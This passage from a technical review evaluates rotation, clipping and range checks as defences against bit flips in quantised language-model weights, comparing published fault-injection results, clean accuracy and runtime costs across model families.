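| 300 | 0.02 | 30 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Up to λ = 3, the method only helps, because the third weight is no larger than the largest of the others. Beyond that, the third weight sets the scale. A top-bit flip then changes it by about its own value, so the error stays at x_j w_j = 6 × 0.10 = 0.6, however large λ becomes. The errors from flips in the other weights keep growing, and at λ = 300 the layer is more vulnerable than it was at the start.

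In this tiny layer, scaling with λ = 3 gives a lower worst error than the Householder reflection did (0.6 against 1.0). In wide layers, rotation gives the lower worst error. Scaling cannot reduce the error from a top-bit flip in channel j below that channel's normal contribution to the output, but rotation can, because it divides the contribution among thousands of weights.

λ also has to suit every output, since they all use the same activation. Suppose a second output has the same weights except that its third weight is 0.30, already equal to its largest. With λ = 3, that weight becomes 0.90 and triples the scale. A flip in the third weight still causes an error of 1.8, and a flip in the first weight now causes an error of 0.18 instead of 0.06.

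Scaling does almost nothing for BF16 weights. An exponent flip multiplies the stored weight by a power of two, so the error is a multiple of x_j w_j, and λ cancels out. Scaling can only change the error by moving a weight to another exponent code, which could do harm if the weight grows past 2 and gains more dangerous bits.

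## Do rotated models survive bit flips?

Rotated models survived every random-fault trial in the current version of Liu and Chen's study. They also withstood many more deliberately chosen flips than unprotected models, though 79 were enough to ruin a rotated OPT-125M. On most of the models, QuaRot-Had, an ordinary rotation borrowed from compression, did as well as RoR, so most of the protection seems to come from rotation in general rather than from RoR's particular design.

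### Random faults

Liu and Chen repeated their random-fault test on four models protected by RoR, at the same bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. They again ran 1,000 trials per model and counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure. The last column below gives the probability that all the failures would occur in the unprotected model if rotation made no difference.

| Model | Failures, unprotected | Failures, RoR | Chance of this split by luck |
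|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 0 | 1 in 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 0 | 1 in 17 billion |

A model with no failures in 1,000 trials may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.3 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. Three of the unprotected models failed in only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of trials, so their results can't establish that rotation lowered the rate. Even if we pool those three models, all four failures would fall on the unprotected side one time in sixteen if rotation had no effect.

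The result for Qwen2.5-7B is much stronger. Rotation cut the model's failure rate from 3.4 per cent to probably below 0.3 per cent, so it prevented roughly nine in ten failures or more.

The highest perplexity was lower with rotation on all four models, and no rotated trial went above 100. But the highest value in a thousand trials depends on one unlucky set of flips, so it is a noisy measure.

These four models do not include OPT-125M, which had the highest failure rate of any unprotected model in the random tests. The first version of the study, from March 2026, tested it with rotation. The unprotected model failed in 107 of 2,000 trials and the rotated one in 2, and the highest perplexity fell from 7,616 to 296. Those results come from an older design based on Householder reflections, so we can't use them to predict how the current design would do on OPT-125M. They do show that a rotated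 model can still fail in around 0.1 per cent of trials. At that rate, a run of 1,000 trials would record no failures more than a third of the time.

The first version also reports averages. Unprotected Qwen2.5-7B had an average perplexity of 375 across its trials because a few disastrous ones pulled the average up. With rotation, the average was 5.60 and the worst trial reached 6.8, compared with 5.41 when no bits flipped. Millions of flips therefore did very little harm once no single flip could cause a huge error.

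At realistic fault rates, the benefit would be small in absolute terms. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, at least one of the roughly 110 decisive bits in unprotected Qwen2.5-7B would flip about once in nine million trials. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip is a much bigger worry than random faults.

### Targeted flips

Liu and Chen tested the defence against chosen flips by running a new progressive bit search on each protected model, for up to 100 flips. The search works on the rotated weights, so it can find weak bits that the rotation created.

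The test measured how many bit flips it took to push the perplexity of eight models above 100. The unprotected models took between 2 and 18 flips. OPT-125M with RoR took 79, more than four times as many as the most resistant unprotected model. With QuaRot-Had, three compact models passed 100 perplexity within 100 flips, and all three withstood more flips with RoR. The other five models had not passed 100 perplexity with either rotation when the test ended.

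Those five ties are weak evidence about which rotation is stronger, because one could fail at the 101st flip and the other at the 1,000th and they would still get the same score on the test.

Some kinds of damage may not show up in perplexity, so Liu and Chen also replayed the recorded flips and tested the damaged models on three question sets. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after all 100 flips. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

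| Test | Questions | RoR | QuaRot-Had |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four subjects | 400 | 71.5% | 71.25% |
| HellaSwag | 100 | 72% | 73% |
| PIQA | 100 | 84% | 85% |

Both rotated models stayed close to their undamaged accuracy, while the unprotected model's accuracy fell sharply. The two rotations differ by only one question on each test, which is too little to be meaningful. A more serious limitation is that these flips were selected to damage the model's text prediction. An attacker who searched for flips that lower exam scores might find more harmful ones.

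Progressive bit search is also a fairly weak substitute for a determined attacker. It needed at least two flips to break an unprotected model, although Liu and Chen had already verified single flips that destroy OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One likely reason is that the search relies on gradients, which predict the effects of small changes well but not those of large changes such as a top-bit flip.

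Other searches outperform progressive bit search on unprotected models. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das (2025) reports that three flips took an INT8 version of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 67.3 per cent to zero on MMLU and multiplied its perplexity by 100,000. When Wang and colleagues flipped bits one at a time, those chosen by AttentionBreaker were also far more likely to break Llama-2-7B than those chosen by progressive bit search. Liu and Chen list AttentionBreaker among the attacks their threat model covers, but they report targeted results only for progressive bit search. The flip counts for rotated models therefore probably overstate how many flips an attacker would need.

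### Recreating a known failure

In the remaining test, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. Liu and Chen took the three verified one-bit failures and worked out how many stored bits the attacker would have to change in the rotated model to produce the same error.

| Model | Bits changed, RoR | Weights changed, RoR | Bits changed, QuaRot-Had | Weights changed, QuaRot-Had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
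| OPT-125M | 1,906 | 512 | 2,714 | 767 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,133 | 2,048 | 12,341 | 3,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12,197 | 4,095 | 12,264 | 4,095 |

The changes recreated the collapse, with perplexities from 2,870 to 204,000 in the RoR models. The same test needed only one to six bits against FaR and two against RADAR, defences that do not use rotation.

The counts are high because the test spreads one big change over a whole column of weights. In Llama-2-7B, rotation spreads the 128-step change from a top-bit flip across 4,096 weights, so each weight moves by only about two of the original steps. A change that small usually alters only a few of an integer's bits. The total in the table comes to about three bits per weight.

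An attacker doesn't need to recreate the original failure exactly, because larger changes to fewer weights can add up to an error of the same size. If the scale stayed the same after rotation, 64 top-bit flips that all pushed the output in the same direction would send as large an error through the outlier channel as the original flip did. They would also disturb the other channels, but that would matter little to an attacker who wanted to wreck the model. If rotation halved the scale, the attacker would need about 128 flips, which is still far below 12,197.

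Recreating the known failure in the protected OPT-125M takes 1,906 bit flips, but progressive bit search ruined the same model with 79. This confirms that the first count is not a lower limit on the flips needed to ruin the model. Liu and Chen acknowledge this in the current version and present the count only as a measure of how widely rotation spreads one particular fault.

After rotation, flipping a single bit no longer causes the known failure. An attacker who has studied the public, unrotated version of a model can't reuse a list of its fatal bits. They have to search the deployed weights again, and they will need many more flips if progressive bit search is their best tool.

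### How much does RoR add to ordinary rotation?

QuaRot-Had is a demanding comparison because it was not designed to protect against bit flips. It gives the channels random signs and then mixes them all with a Hadamard matrix, without identifying which ones are sensitive. If RoR's protection came mainly from ranking the channels, QuaRot-Had should do much worse.

In the targeted tests it did worse only on the three compact models. Its reconstruction cost was also higher in all three cases, by less than 1 per cent on Llama-2-7B and by a factor of two on Qwen2.5-7B.

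The number of weights changed suggests why. RoR's butterfly structure works most naturally when the number of channels is a power of two, as it is in Llama-2-7B. In the affected layer, RoR spread the fault over 2,048 of Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 channels and 512 of OPT-125M's 768. In each case, this is the largest power of two that fits, so RoR appears to split such layers into blocks and mix each block separately. QuaRot-Had spread the fault over almost every channel.

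For a lone outlier, this makes RoR's rotation slightly less effective. The peak of 141 in Qwen2.5-7B would contribute about 3.1 to each channel if spread over 2,048 channels, but about 2.4 if spread over 3,584. QuaRot-Had also spreads the known outlier in OPT-125M more widely than RoR does, yet it withstood a targeted search no longer than RoR. Resistance to such a search must therefore depend on more than how widely the rotation spreads the largest outlier.

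RoR has an advantage on small models in these tests, but the evidence comes from only three models and one type of attack, which can behave erratically. In the first version's results for Qwen2.5-7B, the rotated model's perplexity rose to 43 after four flips and fell back to 8 after six, because later flips partly undid the earlier damage. When perplexity fluctuates that much during an attack, a moderate gap between two crossing points may not be repeatable.

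A developer who already uses a full Hadamard rotation for compression probably has most of the protection that RoR offers against bit flips in INT8 weights. For other developers, the choice between full rotation and RoR depends largely on how much overhead each adds at runtime.

### What changed between the two versions

The first version made stronger claims, although its results were weaker. It compared RoR with an unprotected model, FaR and RADAR, but not with any other rotation, so readers couldn't tell whether the protection came from RoR's own design. The table shows when progressive bit search pushed perplexity above 100 in that version. A range means perplexity crossed 100 between two recorded points.

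| Model | Unprotected | RADAR | RoR, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 31–40 | 61–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4–5 | 81–90 | 31–40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1–2 | More than 19 | 17–18 |

RoR was the strongest defence only on Llama-2-7B. RADAR outlasted it on Llama-3.2-1B, and on Qwen2.5-7B RADAR still had a perplexity of 5.5 at 19 flips, where the recorded results stopped. The paper nevertheless described RoR as the only method that combined full accuracy with reliable protection under sustained attack.

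The results for Qwen2.5-7B have improved a great deal since then. In the current version, the rotated model stays close to its normal accuracy after 100 flips. A plausible cause is that the new butterfly rotation mixes every channel to some extent, not just the flagged outliers. But the measurements changed too. The undamaged model's perplexity is 5.41 in one version and 6.13 in the other, so the new rotation may not explain all of the improvement.

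The paper's first version made its boldest claim, that RoR had made an attack a "physical impossibility", on the basis of the reconstruction test. It reported that the test required 17,877 bit changes for Llama-2-7B and 17,494 for Qwen2.5-7B. The current version reports 12,197 and 6,133. The figures differ partly because the counting method changed. The first version compared weights in a floating-point format, while the current one compares the INT8 values that are actually in memory.

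The claim is reasonable if it is only about recreating one exact fault. Even on the worst graphics card that *GPUThor* tested, only about one bit in 20,000 flipped, so the chance that thousands of specific bits would all be among them is effectively zero. But the claim is wrong about attacks in general, because the paper that makes it also shows that fewer than 70 chosen flips ruined the rotated Llama-2-7B.

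The first version also described OPT-125M's failure rate of 5.35 per cent as the chance that a single random flip would break the model, but each trial behind that figure flipped about 200,000 bits. It also reported that Llama-2-7B with RoR scored 42.1 per cent on MMLU questions after 100 targeted flips, close to its normal 45.2 per cent. That score is hard to reconcile with the perplexity of 127,000 that the same paper gives for the model at that point, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

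The current version drops the claim of impossibility and limits its conclusions to flips in the INT8 weights of linear layers, which makes it more convincing.

### Independent evidence from a game-playing agent

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation as part of an effort to save battery power in robots and similar agents by lowering the chip's voltage, which causes errors in some calculations. The researchers simulated these errors by flipping bits in the results of INT8 matrix multiplications. They assumed that the weights in memory were correct, so their work supports the general idea behind RoR but does not repeat its tests.

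Their main test system, JARVIS-1, plays the video game Minecraft. A language model with about 7.9 billion parameters plans each task, and a much smaller network, the controller, carries out the plan step by step. When only the planner had errors, the agent's success rate dropped sharply at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The controller tolerated bit error rates up to about 10⁻⁴.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of this gap to outlier activations, which the planner has and the controller largely lacks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the planner also performs about fifty times as many multiplications per run, and one bad plan can mislead the agent for hundreds of steps. Better evidence comes from within the planner, where errors did the most harm in the layers whose outputs contain the outliers and feed a normalisation step. In the controller, the harm varied little between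 layers.

The rotation is a standard Hadamard matrix. Xie and colleagues multiplied it into the weights in advance, so that some layers produce rotated outputs and the next layers compensate. The rotation therefore adds no computation while the agent runs.

With rotation as the only protection, the planner's success rate rose by 43 per cent at making a wooden pickaxe and 40 per cent at making a stone one. The average number of steps fell by 33 and 49 per cent respectively. The stated bit error rate for this test, 2 × 10⁻⁵, doesn't fit the paper's other results and may be a misprint. At half that rate, the unprotected planner never succeeded at either task. The paper averages steps only over successful runs, so a planner that always failed would have no average to improve on. The test is reasonable evidence that rotation helped, but not of how much it helped at any particular error rate.

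A clearer measure comes from combining rotation with a range check. The check sets any result outside the expected range to zero. Xie and colleagues ran eight Minecraft tasks with the chip's voltage lowered from 0.9 to 0.75 volts, and compared the success rates with those of an agent that made no errors:

| Protection | Share of the error-free success rate |
|---|---|
| None | Close to zero |
| Range check | 71% |
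| Range check and rotation | 97% |

Rotation recovered most of the performance that the range check had not. On the stone pickaxe task, the two methods together still gave a success rate of 85.6 per cent at a bit error rate of 10⁻², compared with 90.4 per cent at 10⁻⁶. Xie and colleagues also applied both methods to two robot-control models, OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo, and reported large energy savings, but those tests did not separate the effect of rotation from that of the range check.

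They think outliers make the planner fragile because of normalisation, which rescales each token's activations using their overall statistics. In one example, a single error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93 and distorted everything that followed. This probably isn't the full explanation. Many language models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides the activations by a number proportional to their length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so an error of a given size would disturb the division just as much on average. Rotation may also help by lowering the quantisation scales in later layers, so that each flipped bit in their results would cause a smaller error.

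Combining rotation with a range check helps because rotation shrinks the outliers that the check's limits must allow for. The limits can then be tighter, so the check can catch smaller errors. Wide limits were also the suspected reason Ranger failed to protect language models in Coalson and colleagues' tests. Rotating those models first might make a check like Ranger useful, but *CREATE* tested the combination only on faulty calculations.

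## What do clipping and rotation cost?

Clipping mainly reduces accuracy, because it changes what an undamaged model computes. Rotation leaves the computation unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it usually adds work each time the model runs, so its main drawback is slower speed. A developer can limit the accuracy loss by exempting a few important weights from clipping, and the slowdown by merging some rotations into the stored weights.

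### Why clipping loses information and rotation does not

Clipping at a limit of 0.2 turns weights of 0.3 and 1.0 both into 0.2, which permanently erases the difference between them. Rotation is reversible, because multiplying the rotated weights by Q recovers the originals. A rotated INT8 model loses information only when the software rounds its weights to integers.

The size of that loss depends on the quantisation scale s. Rounding errors lie between −s/2 and s/2, and their typical size (root mean square) is about s/√12. The earlier column of 4,096 weights has one weight of 1.0 and the others around 0.02. Its scale is 1/127, so the typical rounding error is about 0.0023, roughly a tenth of an ordinary weight. A random rotation lowers the largest weight to about 0.1, which reduces the typical error to about 1 per cent of an ordinary weight. Rotation therefore makes the INT8 version of this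 column more accurate. A column without outliers gains little accuracy, and may lose a little if rotation increases its largest weight.

Rotating weights that are already in INT8 and rounding them again adds a second rounding error to the first. If both roundings use the same scale, the typical error grows by about 41 per cent. Rotating the original 16-bit weights avoids the second error.

### Clean accuracy after rotation

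The first version of Liu and Chen's study gives each model's perplexity before any bits flip. It also covers RADAR and FaR. RADAR compares a checksum for each group of weights and sets the group to zero if its checksum has changed. FaR moves the work of important neurons onto less important ones.

| Model | Unprotected | RoR | RADAR | FaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 8.00 |
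| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.41 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.06 | 9.19 | 9.06 | 10.12 |

Liu and Chen wrote that RoR matched the unprotected perplexity on every model, but its perplexity on Llama-3.2-1B was 1.4 per cent higher. The two exact matches could also hide a rise of up to 0.6 per cent. All the perplexities in the table match BF16 values rounded to two decimal places, so the software probably calculated them in that format. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart.

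The current version gives clean perplexities for three unprotected models, but its main text has no matching table for the rotated models. The first version's figures may not apply to the new butterfly design. But the rotated Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to its normal exam scores after 100 targeted flips, so rotation alone can't have lowered its scores much.

Results from compression also suggest that the loss is small at eight bits. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) describe rotated Llama-2 models as lossless at six and eight bits, using ordinary rounding and no sample text for calibration. Reducing weights, activations and stored attention data to four bits did raise Llama-2-70B's perplexity, by up to 0.47, and the model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on tasks given without worked examples.

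However, perplexity can understate what a model has lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rotated four models and stored the inputs of every linear layer in four bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent, but accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 per cent. The models mostly lost rare facts. Each model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three knew as one that all three knew.

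Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of facts, so the loss may be a general effect of disturbing a model's activations. INT8 rounding is much finer than 4-bit rounding and should do far less harm. Even so, Liu and Chen's tests (perplexity and three multiple-choice sets) could miss a small loss of rare knowledge.

### Clean accuracy after clipping

Nobody appears to have published a language model's perplexity before and after a one-time clipping of its stored weights to defend against bit flips. The run-time checks that Coalson et al. and Yan et al. tested leave undamaged weights unchanged, so they avoid any loss in performance from clipping those weights. Clipped image classifiers lost little accuracy, but they had been trained with the clipping limit in place.

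Compression research is a better guide because its methods often clip weights too. A lower clipping limit shrinks the scale, which reduces the rounding error in ordinary weights, but it also increases the clipping error in the outliers. Suppose 4,095 weights are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 and share a scale with one weight of 1.0. The next table gives the sum of squared errors at three limits.

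| Limit | Clipping error | Rounding error, INT8 | Total, INT8 | Rounding error, 4-bit | Total, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no clipping) | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.0008 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Clipping to 0.2 cuts the total error to about a seventh in the 4-bit format but multiplies it by thirty in INT8, because INT8's rounding errors were already tiny. The good results that 4-bit methods get from clipping are therefore weak evidence about its effect on error in INT8, the format in which clipping helps most against bit flips.

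Compression software usually tries several clipping limits and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. In this INT8 example that limit would be about 0.98, which would reduce the damage from a top-bit flip by only 2 per cent. A substantial reduction requires a much lower limit, which increases the error.

The clipping limit with the smallest squared error may not give the best accuracy. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) compares two ways of setting the scales in a small convolutional network. A search for the smallest squared error gave 64.6 per cent accuracy, while scales chosen by the language model Fable 5.2 clipped the weights less and gave 69.9 per cent. One explanation, which the paper does not test, is that clipping a lone outlier does little harm, while clipping a group of large weights damages the ones that matter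 most. The result comes from a single run. In the layer that contributed most of the gain, the best of twelve random choices did almost as well, so luck may have played a part.

A search can instead measure how each limit changes the model's output. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) does this for activations, choosing the limit that keeps the compressed model's final output closest to the original's. Because the most extreme values come from only a few tokens, a coarse search can quickly rule out most of the range before a finer one begins. For clipped weights, this kind of search would at least show whether a limit had damaged a super weight.

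### Clipping the outliers but keeping the super weight

Yu and colleagues spare the super weight in four steps:

1. Run one text through the model to find the super weight.
2. Clip the outliers, including the super weight, so that the scale fits the ordinary weights.
3. Round the clipped weights to 4-bit integers.
4. When the model converts the integers back into weights, replace the clipped super weight with its original 16-bit value.

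If the weight of 1.0 in the example is a super weight, restoring it removes the entire clipping error of 0.64 but requires storing one extra number. The total INT8 error is then 0.0008, 25 times smaller than without clipping. A top-bit flip in any of the other 4,095 weights changes that weight by about 0.2, compared with 1 without clipping.

Yu and colleagues report that their procedure lets ordinary rounding work when many more weights share each scale, which saves storage. They did not test it against bit flips. The restored weight is in a 16-bit format, so a flip in its top exponent bit could still ruin the model. But the models they list have at most six super weights each, so a developer could store several copies of each super weight and compare them.

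Other compression methods exempt more weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps four columns of weights in 16-bit form. Each column holds all the weights that multiply one input channel. In Llama-2-7B this adds 0.00003 bits per weight, or about 25 kilobytes. Without the exemption, the model's prediction error rose by 0.067. One super-weight column caused 0.020 of that increase, because compression changed small weights that multiply the same very large activation as the super weight.

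The paper also gives a way to find these columns without running the model, by looking for any whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the column's median. This rule found the known super weights in all three Llama models the paper names. A weight's size relative to its column may therefore be a better guide than its size alone, which was a poor one in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments.

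Exempting entire layers is simpler but less suitable for a defence. *Float8@2bits* (2026) finds that INT8 compression works much better if it leaves out the layers that contain super weights. Keeping one down-projection of Llama-2-7B in 16-bit form would enlarge an INT8 version of the model by about 0.7 per cent, but it would also give each of the layer's roughly 45 million weights a dangerous exponent bit.

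Exempting large activations from a rotation can remove its protection against bit flips. Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik (2026), in *TORQUE*, store the largest values separately before rotating the rest, and may store a few more after the rotation. Each stored value takes 16 bits plus 8 for its position, and an optimiser decides how many are worth the space. This improves compression, but if a layer multiplied a separately stored outlier by the unrotated row of weights, a flip in that row would do as much damage as it would without the rotation.

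### Which rotations can run in advance?

*DFRot* (2024) describes rotation as reducing outliers without making the model more complex. This is true of rotations that the software can merge into the stored weights. If one layer feeds directly into another, the software can multiply the first layer's weights by Q and the second's by Qᵀ before deployment. The first layer then produces rotated activations with no extra computation when the model runs.

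Most language models have a normalisation step between layers, often RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, which rotation does not change, and then multiplies each channel by its own learned number. Liu and Chen point out that this multiplication gives a different result if rotation has already mixed the channels. The software can avoid this by first merging the learned numbers into the next layer's weights, so that RMSNorm only does the division.

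Merging also requires many layers to share the same rotation. Each block adds its output to its input, so both must be rotated in the same way, and the next block receives the rotated sum. A defence like RoR, which uses a different rotation for each layer, therefore cannot be merged.

| Weights that receive the rotated input | Can the rotation be merged? |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value weights | Yes, if all blocks share one rotation |
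| First matrices of the feed-forward part | Yes, if all blocks share one rotation |
| Attention output weights | Only if the rotation stays within each attention head (one of several parts that work in parallel) |
| Down-projection | No, because a nonlinear function comes just before it |

Liu and Chen's three verified single points of failure are all in the matrices listed in the first two rows. In principle, a merged rotation like the one Xie and colleagues used could have spread those outliers without slowing the model.

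Most super weights are found in the down-projection, where the rotation has to be computed each time the layer runs. A Hadamard rotation of 4,096 channels takes twelve stages of 4,096 additions or subtractions, or about 49,000 operations per token. Multiplying the result by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes nearly 17 million multiplications, so the rotation adds about 0.3 per cent to the arithmetic. The rotation also needs very little storage, since its random signs take one bit per channel, or 512 bytes for this layer.

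Developers sometimes rotate smaller blocks of channels to save time, or because their software has no Hadamard matrix of the right size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found widths that QuaRot's code can't handle in 10 of 42 popular open models. In Qwen3-4B, they first rotated the down-projection's 9,728 input channels in 19 blocks of 512. This left some outliers behind, and storing only that input in four bits raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. A full-width rotation took about as long as the block rotation when processing 256 tokens or more, and it reduced the loss of accuracy on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

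Mixing channels in small blocks would also weaken the defence. The examples for one common compression tool use blocks of 128. At that size, a lone outlier's peak falls by a factor of 11, compared with 64 when all 4,096 channels are mixed.

### Measured speed and storage

Liu and Chen timed the current version of RoR on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, with eight texts processed at once. Processing the prompt took 5.2 to 14.1 per cent longer, and generating each token took 0.5 to 9.8 per cent longer. Storage grew by 0.097 to 0.584 per cent, which would be 7 to 41 megabytes for a seven-gigabyte model.

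The first version times RoR against the other two defences on the same type of GPU, using sixteen texts of 2,048 tokens each and BF16 arithmetic.

| Model | Extra time, RoR | Extra time, RADAR | Extra time, FaR | Extra storage, RoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.9% | 63.1% | 337% | 0.23% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.2% | 70.3% | 405% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.1% | 84.1% | 477% | 0.31% |

RoR was by far the fastest of the three, but it still slowed the models far more than expected from its arithmetic. On Llama-2-7B, the first version rotated an average of about 18 channels per layer, which adds less than 1 per cent to the number of calculations. Liu and Chen attribute most of the delay to moving data between the GPU's memory and its processors. They suggest writing specialised code that keeps the rotation's data on the chip.

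Protecting more channels can also take more time. These timings use the standard threshold for choosing outliers, α = 6, which flagged 837 channels across Llama-3.2-1B. Lowering α to 3 flagged 5,253 and cut the perplexity after 50 targeted flips from 11,776 to 158. On Llama-2-7B, the same change nearly tripled the number of flagged channels but lowered perplexity only from 26.3 to 23.9. Liu and Chen did not time α = 3, so the table probably understates the added time for models that need the lower threshold.

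Liu and Chen made all of these measurements themselves, using their own implementations of the rival defences. This matters most for RADAR, whose designers intended it for dedicated hardware and reported less than six kilobytes of extra storage. Liu and Chen's software version had to store an extra number for every weight, which increased storage by 50 per cent. A better implementation might narrow the gap in speed as well.

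The RoR timings come from the H200, but *GPUThor* produced its flips on workstation cards, where RoR's slowdown could be quite different. Turning on ECC on those cards uses more memory than RoR but causes about the same slowdown as RoR does on the H200. ECC also repairs isolated flips exactly, so it is the better first choice where it is available.

Run-time clipping adds delay because the software has to read the weights to check them. Generating one token for a single user requires reading nearly every weight once, so checking the whole model before each response should take roughly as long as generating one more token.

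The final table compares the methods. Entries marked "estimate" come from the arithmetic above, not from timings.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Speed | Memory | Retraining or sample text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping during training | Small loss in image classifiers; unknown in language models | No change | No change | Retraining |
| Clipping once before deployment | No published figure for bit-flip defence in language models | No change | No change | Neither, unless the search for a limit uses sample text |
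| Clipping and restoring the super weight | Good enough for 4-bit rounding with larger groups, according to Yu and colleagues | Almost no change (estimate) | A few 16-bit numbers | One run of the model |
| Range check at run time | No change | About one extra token per check (estimate) | Two limits per layer | Neither |
| Full Hadamard rotation | Lossless for 8-bit Llama-2, according to Ashkboos and colleagues | No change where merged; otherwise about 0.3% more arithmetic at 4,096 channels (estimate) | One bit per channel (estimate) | Neither |
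| RoR | First version: perplexity unchanged on two models, 1.4% higher on a third | Current version: 5.2–14.1% slower on prompts, 0.5–9.8% slower per token | Current version: 0.097–0.584% more | Sample text |

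## Does the protection hold across model families and sizes?

Liu and Chen ran the broadest test of smoothing as a defence against bit flips in language models, but their eight models are all fairly small and use INT8 weights. The table lists the models from each study of clipping or rotation described so far.

| Method | Tested by | Models | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (RoR and QuaRot-Had) | Liu and Chen | OPT-125M, SmolLM2-360M, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12B), Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 7B and 14B) | INT8 |
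| Rotation, with faults in calculations | Xie and colleagues | JARVIS-1 planner (7.9B), OpenVLA, RoboFlamingo | INT8 |
| Range check at run time | Coalson and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | float16 |
| Range check at run time | *BitHydra* | Qwen1.5-1.8B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B | INT8 |
| RangeGuard | Ko and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | BF16 |
| Clipping during training | Stutz and colleagues | Image classifiers only | 8-bit and 4-bit integers |

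The largest model in the table, Qwen2.5-14B, is about a thirtieth the size of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. There is also less evidence for the larger models, because only the targeted search covered all eight of Liu and Chen's models. The random-fault trials included no model above 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Nemo, the only evidence for rotation is one search each, which ended after 100 flips with perplexity still below 100.

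All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. None of them belongs to the Gemma family, and none is a mixture-of-experts model.

No language model in the table has 4-bit weights. *SilentStriker* attacked a 4-bit model, but without smoothing. Rotated 4-bit models already exist, so a test would only require flipping bits in one of them.

Rotation is also untested in BF16, where it can't limit the damage from a flip in the top exponent bit. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, avoids those flips by adopting the range limit from *SBFA*, because extreme weights can cause run-time errors. An in-range flip changes a weight by no more than the width of its layer's range, so rotation should reduce the damage by shrinking the activation that the weight multiplies, as in INT8. Rotation might therefore help a BF16 model if a range check removed the extreme values first.

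### Outliers differ between families

Rotation works best when a layer has one dominant outlier channel. Other models may not follow this pattern, because outliers depend on a model's design. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* reports that outliers are more scattered in OPT-6.7B than in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, where they form compact clusters. The paper links this to OPT's simpler feed-forward block. In LLaMA3 and Falcon-7B, the inputs to the down-projection have stronger outliers in the deeper layers.

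If scattered outliers mean more outlier channels per layer, rotation has more large contributions to spread, and some of them can add up. This might help explain why OPT-125M was among the hardest models to protect, but its small size could also be the reason.

Outliers also persist from block to block. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* traces most massive activations to residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. The activations first appear in a feed-forward part, and the residual connections carry them through the middle of the model. One channel can therefore amplify faults in many blocks. Normalisation shrinks these activations before they reach most weight matrices, which may be why the outlier behind Llama-2-7B's verified fault peaked at only 9.44.

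*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to measure the largest activation magnitude in each of 27 open models. These include newer families such as Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, which differ from the early Llama models in normalisation, feed-forward design and training. The paper also relates each maximum to the error from storing a whole table of numbers in INT8 with one scale.

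A single maximum gives an upper limit on x_j, the activation in the damage formula, but we can't tell from it how many channels come close to that limit or which weights they multiply. Peak size was a poor guide to failure rates in the random tests, so ranking models by their maxima would not reliably rank them by risk. The survey covers Gemma 2, so it could still help test Wang and colleagues' suggestion that milder outliers partly explain Gemma-2-2B's resistance to single flips.

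Diffusion language models may also behave differently. They fill in many missing tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) examined two versions of one such model, LLaDA-8B, and found massive outliers at more tokens than in ordinary language models. A flip in a weight that multiplies these outliers would therefore cause large errors at more positions. Rotation acts on each token separately, so it should still spread out the outliers.

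### Would a model without outliers need smoothing?

Developers could also try to prevent outliers during training. But if a layer's activations were already even, rotation could do harm. With 4,096 channels, a random rotation would raise the largest activation almost fourfold, as it does with perfectly even weights.

Training a model to have more even activations would not make it immune to bit flips, because the training may not shrink the outlier weights that set the INT8 scales. In BF16, a flip in the top exponent bit would still ruin the model.

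None of the bit-flip tests described here used a language model trained to avoid outliers, so it is unknown whether such a model would resist attack. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers trained with clipped weights and language models trained to tolerate faults.

### RoR's mixing setting

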